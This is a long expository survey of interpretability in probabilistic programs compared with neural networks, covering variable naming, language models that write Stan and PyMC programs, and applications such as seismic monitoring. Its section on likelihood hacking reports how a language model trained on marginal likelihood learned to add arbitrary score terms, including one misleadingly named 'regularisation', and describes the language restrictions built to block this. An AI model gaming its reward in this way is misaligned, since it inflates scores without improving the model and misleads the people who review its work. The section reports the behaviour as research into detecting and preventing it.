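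G3 = sample(coin_flip(0.1 if G1, otherwise 0.6))
G4 = G2 or G3
G5 = sample(coin_flip(0.7 if G4, otherwise 0))
```

A computer gets identical answers from both. Wentworth adds that the same mathematics could describe how room temperature and exercise affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work. G1 could be summer, G2 a hot bedroom, G3 a skipped workout, G4 a bad night and G5 an unproductive day.

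Wentworth accepts that causal models were never meant to solve the problem of connecting symbols to objects, but thinks interpretability is exactly this problem. For a neural network, success might mean finding a neuron that responds reliably to trees, though Wentworth says single neurons are probably the wrong place to look. For a probabilistic model, it would mean ignoring a variable's name and working out what the variable tracks. Wentworth considers these basically the same task, and thinks we are no better at it for one kind of system than the other. A neural network at least has no variable names that could make people think they understand it.

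### McDermott's warning

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized AI researchers who gave the main loop of a program a name like UNDERSTAND. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes his advice to call the loop G0034 instead and see whether anyone still believes that it "implements some part of understanding". McDermott called these flattering names "wishful mnemonics". According to *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (Paine, 2009), a blog post named after McDermott's paper, the names describe what a programmer would like the program to do, and McDermott admitted to using them too.

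Some programs of the time represented the idea that happiness is a state of mind by linking a symbol called HAPPINESS to one called STATE-OF-MIND. McDermott suggested renaming the second symbol G1073, which makes the link look much less impressive. In the essay *Truly Part of You*, Eliezer Yudkowsky replaces all the names, after which nobody could tell whether the program was about happiness or hamburgers. Wentworth's description of the sprinkler labels as "suggestively-named LISP tokens" echoes that essay. (LISP was a popular language for AI programs.)

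Doubts about the contrast with neural networks also predate Wentworth. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) questions the common claim that linear models, which just add up weighted inputs, are interpretable and deep networks are not.

McDermott's criticism applies less to probabilistic programs than to the programs it was originally about. The HAPPINESS symbol had no connection to anything outside the program, but the `y` in the eight-schools program holds numbers that came from real students. One commenter on Wentworth's post objected that a model's labels come with its data, so deleting them turns a model of a known process into a model of an unknown one. This objection is good for observed variables but weaker for latent variables, which are connected to the data only through the model's own equations.

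Wentworth's argument and the replies to it suggest a procedure for testing the names in any program:

1. Replace the names with meaningless strings and see what a reader can still work out.
2. Compare each named variable with an independent measurement of the thing it is named after.
3. Count the parts that software learned and nobody named.

### What a reader can recover without the names

A careful reader can learn a lot from the renamed sprinkler program. G1 can affect G5 only through G4, so once the value of G4 is known, the other variables add no information about G5. G2 and G3 can explain each other away. If G4 is true, the probability of G2 is 0.45, and it falls to 0.14 if G3 is also true. But without knowing what G4 and G5 stand for, the reader can't tell whether 0.7 is a sensible value in the last line or whether the program leaves out an important cause.

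The program therefore remains structurally interpretable, meaning that a person can follow how its parts combine, whatever they are called. It loses its naming interpretability, which requires names that match what the variables stand for. A commenter who works on probabilistic programming used this distinction to answer Wentworth. They conceded that software that learns programs from data often produces uninformative names, but said the structure usually stays legible because people designed the building blocks.

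The commenter's examples were a 2015 system by Lake and colleagues that learns programs for drawing handwritten characters, and a 2019 system by Saad and colleagues that learns programs for time series. The 2019 system builds each program from a small stock of patterns, such as trends, cycles and sudden changes. If 80 of 100 programs drawn from the posterior contain a cycle, the series is periodic with probability 0.8. This conclusion doesn't rely on a variable name, because "cycle" describes the form of an equation, which anyone can check. But the program doesn't show what causes the cycle. A shop's sales might peak every seventh day because of weekend visitors or a weekly discount, and the program would look the same.

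Another commenter defended explicit networks by arguing that they restrict what a system can compute. If researchers discovered that a neural network was running Bayesian inference on some large network of variables, it would be a big advance in interpretability, even if they couldn't read the variables. Anyone who builds the explicit network has that knowledge from the start. Renaming the variables doesn't weaken this argument, since the restriction on how G1 can affect G5 doesn't depend on their names. One reply was that neural networks and Bayesian networks are both circuits that limit which parts can influence which. But the limits in the sprinkler program correspond to claims about causes that a person can dispute, whereas a typical neural network connects every unit in one layer to every unit in the next. However, the restriction doesn't apply inside any line of the program that contains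 a neural network.

How much do people rely on names when they read code? Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, gave 50 computer science students short ordinary programs and asked what each would output for a given input. Some programs had meaningless names, some had plausible but misleading names, and some had a scrambled order of execution. The 600 answers were correct at these rates:

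| Version | All | JavaScript | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.5% | 43% | 38% |
| Meaningless names | 38.7% | 21% | 53% |
| Misleading names | 38.0% | 26% | 50% |
| Scrambled order | 34.1% | 26% | 43% |
| Meaningless names and scrambled order | 31.1% | 16% | 48% |

Overall, changing the names did less harm than scrambling the structure. But with about 120 answers per version, a gap of 2 points could easily be due to chance, and it combines opposite results in the two languages. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the original Python names encouraged hasty guesses. Even the "original" versions called every function `myFunct`, so the experiment did not measure the effect of removing the function's name, which is often the most informative one.

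Predicting a program's output also requires understanding only its structure. A student can run the renamed sprinkler program by hand without knowing that it is about sidewalks. The experiment therefore supports the claim that readers can follow a program's structure without meaningful names, but it doesn't test whether they could judge a model's assumptions.

In most versions, correct answers tended to be quicker than wrong ones, but with misleading names they were slower. This suggests that students who answered quickly had trusted the names. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) reports a similar weakness in language models, which made more high-confidence errors when names were misleading. Both results fit Wentworth's worry that a wrong name can be worse than no name at all.

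A renaming test for probabilistic programs should therefore include misleading names as well as meaningless ones. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) uses a design that would work here. It compares the original program with one that uses placeholders such as `var0` and one that borrows its names from an unrelated program. On one set of tasks it also withholds the written description of the problem, which would reveal what the new names hide. The misleading version of the sprinkler program could use the names from the sleep example. Readers would answer some questions about structure, such as whether G1 can affect G5 directly, and others about content, such as which probability looks wrong. A reader who disputed the probability of a hot bedroom would be relying on the names alone, because the program is actually about rain.

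### Checking a name against measurements

Several commenters thought that Wentworth had blurred the difference between models that people build and models that software learns. Engineers who write a model can decide what each variable means and connect it to the world to match, for example by taking the season from a calendar and `sprinkler` from a sensor on the valve. A trained neural network has no such decisions to look up. The reply was that variables in handwritten software also drift away from what they are supposed to represent, and that this causes many common bugs. A sensor might report an open valve when the water is off. People chose every name in the Imperial model, but the dispute over whether Sweden had "closed schools" was still partly about what a name meant.

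The difference between built and learned models is clearest when nobody observes a variable. Suppose the sprinkler program has to learn its probabilities from a record of only the season and whether the sidewalk was wet. The sidewalk is wet on 46% of spring days and 64% of summer days. All of these settings fit the record perfectly:

| Setting | Rain in spring | Rain in summer | Sprinkler in spring | Sprinkler in summer |
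|---|---|---|---|---|
| The author's numbers | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Rain and sprinkler exchanged | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Sprinkler never runs | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0 | 0 |

In the second setting, the variable called `rain` behaves like the sprinkler. As with the pollster's error, the data can't determine which setting is right, and only a prior or another measurement can give the names their meaning. Similarly, engineers can swap two hidden units in a neural network, along with their connections, without changing any output. On this point, Wentworth is right that the two kinds of system face the same problem.

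Someone could test the program that uses the author's numbers by installing a rain gauge and a water meter and comparing their records with the program's inferences. On wet summer days, the program gives rain a probability of 0.16 and the sprinkler 0.94. If these probabilities are accurate, then over 100 such days the gauge should record rain on about 16 and the meter should show the sprinkler running on about 94.

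Suppose the gauge records rain on 15 days, which is close enough, but the sprinkler ran on only 70 days. The owner finds that street-cleaning trucks also wet the sidewalk, so the variable called `sprinkler` stood for every source of water except rain. The program predicted wet sidewalks correctly, so a posterior predictive check on wetness would not have revealed the mislabeling.

The wrong name matters when somebody acts on it. The owner wants a dry sidewalk in summer and asks what would happen if the sprinkler stayed off. The program predicts that the sidewalk would be wet only on the 10% of days when it rains. If the trucks come independently of the rain and the sprinkler, the true figure is about 35%. Renaming the variable to `other_water` would have warned the owner that turning off the sprinkler might not keep the sidewalk dry. Adding a separate variable for the trucks would also correct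 the prediction.

These measurements need to cover the conditions in which people will use the model. One commenter described a hand-written tree detector that looks for green pixels, and called it interpretable because anyone can see that it will fail in autumn. Another replied that if it fails in autumn, it isn't a tree detector and the name is wrong. A reader can foresee this failure from the code, but only by ignoring the name. The programmer at least supplies a list of names to test, whereas researchers studying a neural network would first have to find the neuron and then show it pictures of bare trees to discover the failure.

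A laboratory can check `flu` in the clinic program with a swab, but some variables can't be measured directly, such as `tau`, the spread between coaching effects in the eight-schools program. The meaning of `tau` comes from its place in the equations, which a reader can check, and from the meaning of the effects. Measurements can also have misleading names. Mitchell points out that AI researchers name tests after the skills they hope to measure. High scores on tests of "reading comprehension" led to headlines about computers that read better than people, although the tests covered only a narrow version of the skill.

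### Counting the parts nobody named

The sprinkler program has five variables, all named by its author. Suppose the author replaces the line for `wet` with a small neural network that has two inputs and eight hidden units. This adds 33 learned weights, none of which has a name. A reader still knows that the network takes only `rain` and `sprinkler` as inputs and predicts `wet`. The reader can also test all four combinations of inputs, which would be impossible if there were thousands of inputs.

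The main objection in a later review of Wentworth's post concerns the number of parameters. If a probabilistic program solves a problem with 5 unlabeled parameters and a neural network needs 5,000, the program is obviously easier to interpret. If the program needs a trillion and the network a quadrillion, the difference hardly matters. At one parameter a minute, a person could check the 5 in five minutes and the 5,000 in about two working weeks, but a trillion would take 1.9 million years. The reviewer thinks Wentworth's title goes too far, and that a more defensible claim would be that probabilistic systems can be "giant inscrutable messes too".

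A reply to the review lists two situations in which a probabilistic model can use far fewer parameters. Either people understand the process well enough to constrain the model tightly, as in physics experiments, or the data are so noisy that a simple model extracts all the information in them. The eight-schools program, which has ten unknowns for eight very uncertain estimates, is an example of the second. According to the reply, flexible probabilistic models would probably need about as many parameters as neural networks in other situations.

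Most variables in a general AI might have no names to test. In *Inscrutability was always inevitable, right?*, AI safety researcher Byrnes (2025) asks whether the source code of such a system would contain facts like "tires are usually black". If it did, the code would be so long that it would be basically inscrutable, since there are many kinds of tires, some aren't black, and mud changes their color. If it didn't, a learning algorithm would have to discover these facts. That algorithm might be short and readable, but so was the one that produced the language model GPT-3. Byrnes expects a probabilistic model to need fewer parts than a neural network of the same ability, but still millions, billions or trillions, most of them unlabeled.

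Large readable models exist. The probabilistic programming researcher who replied to Wentworth named three: the game engine Unity, which simulates physical scenes; Pixar's RenderMan, which simulates light; and GLEAMviz, which simulates epidemics. Perhaps no one person understands all of Unity, but its engineers can divide the work and look up what each part is for. These examples refute another commenter's claim that any model simple enough to interpret is too simple to be useful. They don't answer Byrnes's objection, because people wrote them one part at a time and each covers a limited subject. The researcher acknowledged that software was only beginning to learn to write such models.

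Others still hope to learn a world model that people can read. In *Toward Universal and Interpretable World Models for Open-Ended Learning Agents*, Da Costa proposes sparse Bayesian networks, in which each variable depends directly on only a few others, and says that they "may be both interpretable and computationally scalable". Sparse connections would make the structure easier to understand, since a reader could study a few connected variables at a time, but they wouldn't supply names for the variables. A 2025 plan, *Research Agenda*, aims for an "easily interpretable, well-structured world-model" powerful enough to help solve AI alignment. One reader responded that this would require a nearly complete solution to program induction, the automatic discovery of programs from data.

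Software could also add the missing names afterwards. Language models can already suggest names for the variables in scrambled code, but *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) found that wrong but plausible names persisted when Claude Opus 4.6 reconstructed a program. Every new name would need the same test as the old ones. In a model with a billion parts, testing every name at a minute each would take one person about 1,900 years, so auditors would have to rely on samples. If they tested 300 names at random and found no errors, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all the names were wrong. Nearly 10 million names could still be wrong, and the sample would not identify them.

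## Letting language models write the programs

When Staton asked who would write a model of the world, only a statistician with plenty of time could reliably do it. Farhang, Erickson and colleagues write in *AgentBayes* that each round of writing, fitting and revising a model can take days or weeks, so scientists often settle for a simpler one. Older software that searched for models automatically still needed experts, who, as *RefineStat* explains, first had to design a small language of permitted models and a method for searching it. For example, the system that builds time series from trends, cycles and sudden changes could never suggest that a strike had closed the shop.

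Large language models have learned from text on most subjects and from a great deal of code. Given the eight-schools data, a language model might suggest adding hours of coaching as a variable. Language models can now also write a complete probabilistic program, test it and revise it. This removes much of the labor, but the readable program now comes from a neural network whose workings nobody can read.

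### From a question to a program

*From Word Models to World Models* (2023) proposed having a language model translate sentences into a probabilistic program and an inference algorithm do the reasoning. Suppose a user writes, "It's summer and the sidewalk is wet. Did it rain?" The language model could write the sprinkler program, turn the first sentence into two `observe` lines, and have the program return `rain`. Inference then gives a 0.16 probability that it rained. The language model could also answer directly, but then there would be no program to inspect.

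*Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (2025) extends the idea to open-ended questions by having a language model write a small probabilistic model for each one. Suppose the user adds that a street-cleaning truck sprayed the sidewalk at dawn. A fixed sprinkler program can't use this information because it has no variable for the truck. A program written on demand can include one, and the probability of rain then falls back to 0.10, its usual value in summer, because the truck fully explains the water. When tested on questions about imaginary sports contests, the synthesized programs matched people's judgments better than the same language model did when it answered without a program. This is evidence about how people think, which was the study's subject, but it doesn't show that the programs' answers are correct, because people's judgments can be wrong.

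Systems for scientific data add a cycle of testing:

1. The user supplies a question, some data and a short description.
2. The language model drafts a program.
3. An inference algorithm computes the posterior.
4. Software calculates diagnostics and a predictive score, and the language model looks for what the program gets wrong.
5. The language model revises the program, and the cycle repeats from step 3.

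### Getting a valid draft

Small language models make many mistakes in step 2. Some stop the program, such as naming a standard deviation `sd` instead of `sigma`, the name PyMC uses. Others change the model without causing an error, such as writing `sigma=sigma**2`, which makes PyMC treat a variance as a standard deviation.

*RefineStat* tests five open models with up to 8 billion weights and checks each statement as the model writes it. If a statement uses a distribution that doesn't exist, a wrong argument name or an undefined variable, the model must rewrite it. The finished program must then pass at least five of seven checks, which include R-hat and divergences. If it fails, the model rewrites the priors or the likelihood. Among the programs that pass, the system keeps the one that best predicts left-out observations. The selected programs often matched or beat those from larger commercial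 models such as OpenAI's o3. But all seven checks concern the reliability of the computation, so the squared `sigma` could pass them all, and only the comparison of predictions would count against it.

In *AI4BayesCode*, Zou, Jiang and Chen (2026) have the user confirm a model before the system writes code for it. In their example, a user types an informal description of a regression that selects which predictors matter. The system identifies three missing priors, offers choices for each, and displays the completed model as formulas, a diagram and a table. Once the user confirms these, it writes a sampler, a C++ program that draws from the posterior of that one model. The file is 33 kilobytes long and few users will read it, so transparency depends on the approved formulas and on a guarantee that the code matches them.

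Zou and colleagues tested this on 136 models, using Claude Opus 4.7. Every sampler passed the system's own checks within five attempts. They then compared the samplers with existing software, where there was any, on 100 simulated datasets per model. For 135 of the models, the typical R-hat was at most 1.01, so the sampler and the existing software were drawing from nearly the same posterior.

The checks account for much of this success. When the researchers switched them off and generated 80 samplers for 16 of the models, only 43 were free of common coding errors, and only 28 of those worked properly when run. Most of the 136 descriptions came from published Stan programs, which the language model had probably seen in training. Because the data came from the models themselves, the test shows only that the code solves the stated model. Zou and colleagues warn that silent errors can survive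 all the checks and recommend confirming important results in an established language.

### Criticizing and revising

Dürr (2026), in *AutoStan*, runs the whole cycle with an ordinary coding agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 56 lines of general instructions. In one test the agent received 500 pairs of numbers with no explanation. The true relationship was a wave with an upward trend, the noise was larger in the middle, and about 6% of the points were errors, off by 10 to 15 units. The agent wrote a Stan program, saw its score on 200 further points, and kept or reversed each change. The score is the average negative logarithm of the density given to each new point, so lower is better:

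| Round | Main change | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Straight line, normal errors | 2.159 |
| 1 | Curve, errors with heavy tails | 1.318 |
| 2 | Wave instead of the curve | 1.306 |
| 5 | Noise that varies along the line | 1.285 |
| 9 | Separate component for the bad points | 1.233 |
| 11 | More flexible noise | 1.226 |

Somebody who knew the true process would score 1.144. TabPFN, a neural network that makes predictions from tables of data, scored 1.25, and it tied with the program on a smaller version with 68 points. The readable program was therefore no less accurate than TabPFN here, although this was a simple problem with one predictor. The final program also estimates that about 6% of the points are bad, while TabPFN gives predictions without a model that anyone could question.

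AgentBayes separates the two roles. An agent called the Interactor explores the data and the fitted models by writing its own analyses and plots. It sends a short report to the Modeler, which writes several different Stan programs and fits them. Farhang and colleagues compared the results with programs by experts on five datasets from the posteriordb collection. This time a higher score is better:

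| Dataset | Expert's program | AgentBayes |
|---|---|---|
| Eight schools | −30.70 | −30.51 |
| Ages and lengths of dugongs | 22.52 | 24.90 |
| Deaths after heart surgery | −40.29 | −38.49 |
| Peregrine falcon counts | −142.19 | −148.23 |
| Radon in houses | −17,020 | −16,286 |

AgentBayes selects its best program using the same score shown in the table, so a small lead, such as 0.19 on the eight schools, could come from picking whichever of several programs scored highest by chance. The radon result is much too large to explain this way.

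The radon data contain 12,573 measurements of a radioactive gas, along with the floor of the house and the uranium level in the county. The Interactor found that about 2% of the floor numbers were 9, while the rest ran from 0 to 3, and flagged the 9s as a possible code for something else. The expert's program treats floor as an ordinary number, so it reads a 9 as the ninth floor. The Interactor also found that uranium varied within 73 of the 386 counties, which makes no geological sense. Farhang and colleagues later traced this to the benchmark, which had merged counties with the same name in different states. The agent never found the cause, but the Modeler gave the unexplained variation its own coefficient, which kept it from distorting the main effect of uranium.

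These errors were in the data, so nobody could have found them by reading the expert's program. They explain only part of the gain. Without the Interactor, the system missed both errors and still beat the expert by 448 points, compared with 734 for the full system. The new program is also harder to interpret. It includes an effect of uranium differences within a county, and a geologist who didn't know about the merged counties would wonder what that meant.

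### Choosing the next experiment

Those tests used existing data, whereas the system in Murphy's (2026) *Model Discovery Agent* chooses its own experiments. It uses the language model only to propose models, and weights each candidate using an approximation to the marginal likelihood. It then picks an experiment for which the leading candidates predict different results. If even the best candidate predicts badly, the system prompts the language model for new ones.

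One set of tasks is to find the formula for the speed of a simulated chemical reaction that may depend on seven inputs, using 25 experiments. The simplest true formula is

rate = k × E × C / (K + C)

where E is the amount of enzyme, C is the concentration of the substance it converts, and k and K are constants. The rate rises with C and then levels off. After 15 experiments the system had found this formula, with a prediction error of 0.002. Anything below 0.05 counts as a pass.

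A second reaction also depended on temperature and on an inhibitor, a substance that slows the enzyme. The system found the correct formula but multiplied it by three further factors, for a second ingredient, the product and the acidity. Its error of 0.033 still passed, but a chemist who read the formula might wrongly conclude that acidity affected this reaction. In a third case the system chose the wrong formula and failed, while a rival method passed. Overall, the system needed fewer experiments than its rivals to predict well. Murphy scores predictions and doesn't require the true mechanism, because different mechanisms can predict the same results. That may be enough for an engineer, but someone who wants the formula to explain the reaction needs the stricter test of whether the mechanism is correct.

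Results depend on the inference algorithm as well as on what writes the programs. Murphy tested several versions of the system on simulated neurons, giving each the same candidate models and experiments. In one example, the error was 0.38 for the version that allowed for random behavior inside the cell and 7.41 for a version that ignored this randomness and used a cruder approximation.

*A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery* (2026) applies sequential Monte Carlo with whole programs as the particles. The language model proposes new programs, and the data determine their weights. According to the paper, the language model's ability to propose relevant structures limits what this process can discover. The weights add up to one even if none of the proposed programs is right, so a high weight doesn't show that a program is correct.

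### Raising the score without improving the model

Marginal likelihood is an attractive score for automated science because it needs no human judge. But it is meaningful only if the program is a proper probability model, and most probabilistic programming languages let the programmer add any number to the score. Karwowski and colleagues show what happens when a language model is trained to maximize this score.

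Take a single coin flip. An honest program with a flat prior gives heads and tails a probability of 0.5 each. Adding 3 to the logarithm of the density multiplies both by e³, or about 20.1:

| | Honest program | With 3 added |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.5 | 10.04 |
| Tails | 0.5 | 10.04 |
| Total | 1 | 20.09 |
| Log score, whichever side lands up | −0.69 | 2.31 |

The second program scores better for either result, although its model of the coin is no better. A probability of 10 is impossible. The added number doesn't change the posterior, because it cancels when Bayes' rule divides by the marginal likelihood. R-hat and posterior predictive checks would therefore look the same.

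Write Z(y) for the marginal likelihood that a program reports for data y. Karwowski and colleagues say that a program exhibits likelihood hacking if, for some setting of its inputs,

Σ Z(y) ≠ 1

where the sum runs over every dataset that could have occurred. (For continuous data, an integral replaces the sum.) A total other than 1 isn't proof of cheating. With every constant included, the eight-schools program has a total of one half, because Stan cuts off the negative half of the prior for `tau` without rescaling the rest. That only lowers its score.

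In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights, wrote PyMC programs for three coin flips. The reward was the log marginal likelihood, which cannot exceed zero for coin flips if the program's probabilities for all possible results sum to one. At each training step, the researchers had the model write 800 programs and adjusted it toward those with higher rewards. Three flips have only eight possible results, so the researchers could add up the probabilities and check whether they summed to one.

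The researchers ran the training twice, for 29 and 28 steps. At the first regular check, at step 5, one of the eight sampled programs failed in each run. Some programs had rewards between 7 and 20, the cap they had set. A log score of 20 corresponds to a "probability" of about 485 million. Every program with a reward above 3 included an arbitrary term in its score.

One of these terms looked like this, slightly simplified:

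```
pm.Potential('regularisation', -10 * log(abs(p - 0.5) + 0.000001))
```

A regularizer normally discourages extreme values by lowering their score. This term raises the score by at least 6.9 for every possible value of `p`, and by 46 when `p` is 0.51. Other programs called similar terms `bias_prior` or described them as improving the model. The misleading name need not be deliberate, since human programmers often use this instruction for regularization and usually name it accordingly, but a reviewer who trusted the name would miss the problem.

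The exploit did not originate in training. The researchers' prompt listed the instruction it uses among those allowed, and their catalog includes an example from the first batch of programs. Across seven untrained language models, fewer than 1% of programs contained a suspected exploit. During training, 4.6% of valid programs in one run and 3.6% in the other used the instruction, and only 106 of about 34,600 earned a positive reward. The experiment shows that exploits appear early and can earn very high rewards, but not that they come to dominate.

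A longer experiment on regression, with a larger language model writing Stan, was also inconclusive on that point. The share of exploits didn't clearly rise over 200 steps, and the model settled on a few ordinary programs. Still, its most successful exploit scored 1,842 when the average was about −3. The important line was

```
target += sum(residual.^2);
```

which raises the score as the predictions get further from the data. Anyone who knows Stan would see that this is absurd. One of the prompts had, however, shown the language model an example that scored the same data twice.

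### A language without the loophole

Karwowski and colleagues prevent likelihood hacking with three restrictions on the language:

1. The program must observe each data point exactly once, and can't use it for anything else beforehand.
2. The program can't add an arbitrary number to the score.
3. The program can't add two probability densities together.

The first rule prevents double counting. Observing a continuous value with density 4 twice, for example, would contribute 16 instead of 4. The rule also stops a program from reading the data before assigning it a probability. A program that read a coin flip and then gave the observed result a probability of 0.99 would assign the two possible results a total probability of 1.98. The third rule is needed because two densities that each total 1 add up to 2. The language does allow a weighted mixture of them, which still totals 1.

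The researchers prove, one instruction at a time, that every program that obeys these rules has a total of exactly 1. The probabilities of all the values a "sample" line can draw add up to 1. So do the probabilities of all the values an "observe" line's data point could have taken, given everything earlier in the program. Combining such lines keeps the total at 1. For example, with two flips of a coin and a flat prior, two heads have probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, and so do two tails. Each mixed order has probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, and the four probabilities add up to 1.

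For these programs the score means what it should:

average log score on new data = constant − KL(truth, program)

The constant is the same for all programs, so a higher average score means that a program's predictions are closer to the truth. The programs have to be scored on data that the language model did not see when it wrote them. Otherwise, a language model that sees three heads can write a prior that puts nearly all its weight on a coin that always lands heads, and the program follows every rule and gets an almost perfect score on those flips.

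SafeStan applies the restrictions to Stan programs before inference starts. It forbids `target +=`, requires exactly one prior for each parameter, and allows only Stan's built-in distributions. To see how much this rules out, the researchers collected 1,163 existing Stan models and used a language model to translate them. The language model classified 315 as needing no change and another 406 as needing only a mechanical one, 62% in total. The researchers ran both versions of those models to confirm that the results matched.

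The most common obstacle was a flat prior over an unlimited range, which leaves a model without a valid marginal likelihood. Mixtures were another obstacle. The eight-schools program that allows for undelivered coaching is legitimate, but SafeStan would reject it for using `target +=`. The team estimates that supplying proper priors and adding a built-in mixture instruction would raise the compatible share to 79.5%. The remaining models use more specialized calculations, so modelers would have to give up either SafeStan or the model.

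The same team's SafePyMC inspects PyMC models after Python has built them. It rejected all 20 exploits in a test set and accepted the one honest program, but one program is too few to estimate how often it raises false alarms. The tool also can't catch everything, because Python code can alter a model while it runs. Penalizing suspicious programs during training appears to help. Among programs sampled for checking, 11 of 961 had probabilities that didn't total 1 in runs without penalties, compared with none of 638 in runs where either a simple version of SafeStan or a second language model judged the programs. The simple checker flagged eight of 4,800 programs, five of them only because a comment mentioned the forbidden instruction.

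A program can still inflate its score if the score isn't calculated from the protected density. AutoStan calculates its score from a list of log-likelihoods that the agent's own program outputs, so a program that added 3 to every entry would improve its score by 3. Dürr reports no such case, and the agent's scores stay close to what the true process would achieve. A separate, trusted calculation of the likelihoods would rule out this kind of inflation.

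### What people can still check

A program written by a language model is as open to inspection as one written by a person. Anyone can change a prior, rerun the program, or compare a latent variable with a measurement. But it is harder than with a person's program to find out why it was written the way it was.

In Dürr's regression, the component for bad points at first had an unknown spread. The sampler then mixed up the two components, and R-hat rose to 1.52. The agent looked at the data and fixed the spread at 10, which solved the problem. In the finished program the spread is just the number 10, so a reader can't tell whether it came from knowledge of the measuring instrument, from the data or from a need to help the sampler. A human author might remember the reason. A language model can also give a reason when asked, but its answer is new text and may not describe what led to the choice.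 The session record is better evidence, so users should keep it with the program.

Outside knowledge can also enter a model unannounced. In another run, Dürr gave the agent football results with meaningless column names. The agent remarked that the table looked like "a sports-style matchup dataset" and wrote a model with attack and defense strengths. The guess was right, but the data hadn't established it. The agent also sometimes chose priors after studying the data. Such a prior doesn't represent what anyone believed beforehand, and using the same data twice can make the model too confident. SafeStan can't detect this because the prior appears in the program as an ordinary number.

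The finished text also leaves out the failed attempts. On one of Dürr's artificial datasets, the agent added a bend to a set of straight lines after ten rounds of changes. The bend improved the score, but the true process had none. On another, the agent's best program scored slightly better than the true process itself. Dürr attributes both results to repeated testing on the same held-out data. A reader who saw only the final program would have no reason to doubt the bend, but one who knew about the ten rounds could ask for the obvious remedy, a test on data that the agent had never used.

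AutoStan's records include the changes it reversed, and AgentBayes sends its failed programs back to the Interactor, so people could examine those alternatives. But no log can include models that the language model never proposed. Farhang and colleagues acknowledge that biases in the underlying model may affect both the programs it proposes and the patterns it reports. Five runs of the same model are less independent than five experts, because every run draws on the same training. Language models also write misspecified programs, which made up at least 15% of the working code from each of the nine language models in Xu and colleagues' *Calibration, Not Compilation*. An education researcher reviewing an automatically written eight-schools program would therefore benefit from listing the likely influences on test scores before opening it. Otherwise, reviewers may discuss only the variables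 already in the program.

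## Deciding whether a program can replace a neural network

In Dürr's regression test, an agent wrote a program that predicted about as well as a neural network, but most jobs that neural networks do are less tidy. Four questions help to decide whether a program could take over a particular job:

1. Does anyone understand the process well enough to write it down? For Captchas the answer is yes, and for ordinary photographs it is no.
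2. How much data is there? Eight noisy estimates are too few to train a network from scratch, while millions of labeled images can teach it details that no author would think to include.
3. How soon must the answer arrive? An epidemiologist can wait overnight for a posterior. A car approaching a pedestrian needs an answer in a fraction of a second.
4. Who must be able to dispute it? Few people want to argue with a film recommendation, but a government accused of breaking a treaty will ask for the reasoning.

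### Listening for nuclear tests

An explicit model suits monitoring for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on all four counts. Physicists know how fast seismic waves travel through the Earth. There are few explosions to learn from, since North Korea's six nuclear tests were the only known ones between 1999 and 2019. The main automatic list of events comes out six hours after the recordings, which leaves time for computation. And any of the 187 states that have signed the treaty might have to defend or dispute a claim that someone set off a bomb.

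The treaty's monitoring organization, the CTBTO, uses a Bayesian system called NET-VISA. Other software first reduces each station's recordings to detections, each with a time, direction and strength. NET-VISA then works out which detections came from the same event. Its model assumes that events can happen anywhere but are more likely where earthquakes have struck before. The probability that a station detects an event depends on the event's size and distance, and the waves arrive at the time physics predicts, plus or minus a random error. Some detections are only noise. The search proposes events that would explain the detections, reassigns detections among them, adjusts their locations and deletes events with too little support. Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues (2025) call this search heuristic in *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA*. It looks for the single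 most probable set of events, so it doesn't return a full posterior.

NET-VISA was compared with a program from the 1990s that tries every point on a grid covering the Earth. Between July 2018 and July 2019, NET-VISA found 86% of the events on the analysts' final list, and the older program found 70%. The list did not include 53% of the events NET-VISA proposed and 56% of those the older program proposed. The analysts still started from the older program's output, which should have favored that program. After they also began checking NET-VISA's additional events in 2018, they recorded about seven more events a day.

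CTBTO (2026) reports that its technical working group approved NET-VISA in 2025 as the new starting point for the analysts' review. The approval is strong evidence that an explicit model can do an important job, but the comparison did not include a neural network.

The model also made it easy to answer the objection that assigning a higher probability to events in earthquake zones could make the system overlook a bomb in a place with few earthquakes. The developers looked up the scores for North Korea's 2013 nuclear test and found a total of 821.5, to which the location had contributed −12.7. Among all the events in that year's data, the location term ranged from −4.4 to −23.8, so it could barely have affected an event with so much other evidence. It could matter more for a small explosion that only a few stations detected.

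NET-VISA does not use the raw recordings. *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (Russell, 2017) describes a successor, SIGVISA, that models the waveforms and keeps latent variables with a physical meaning, such as the arrival time of each wave. SIGVISA was still a research prototype in 2020.

### Characters and objects

Vision is harder to write as a program than wave travel, and the best-known success handles only handwritten characters. The 2015 system by Lake and colleagues represents each character as a short program of pen strokes. In the main test, it was given one example of an unfamiliar character and had to pick out another example of it from 20 candidates. It was wrong 3.3% of the time, compared with 4.5% for people and 8% for the best neural network in the comparison. The system had learned from recordings of people's pen movements, whereas the networks learned from images.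 By 2019, a neural network trained on more characters had reached an error rate of 1.5%. But the 2015 system can also split a character into strokes and write new examples of it, which a classifier can't do.

*3DP3* (2021) applies the same idea to household objects, using a program written in Gen to find each object's position and orientation from a camera that also records depth. The program arranges objects in an imaginary scene, renders the depth image the camera would have taken, and compares it with the real one. The model treats every observed point as either close to a rendered point or a stray. It also represents contact between objects, so that a bowl can rest on a table instead of hovering near it. The system needs only five synthetic images to learn an object's shape.

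The rival was DenseFusion, a neural network from 2019. The table gives the share of real test images in which the estimate was within half a centimeter, for five of the 21 objects:

| Object | DenseFusion | 3DP3 |
|---|---|---|
| Bowl | 50% | 93% |
| Scissors | 20% | 75% |
| Large clamp | 25% | 68% |
| Mug | 92% | 89% |
| Tuna can | 91% | 81% |

The program did better on 17 objects, worse on three and equally well on one. When the limit was two centimeters, the two methods tied on 17 of the 21. A robot that has to grip a pair of scissors might need the extra precision, but one that only has to avoid the scissors wouldn't.

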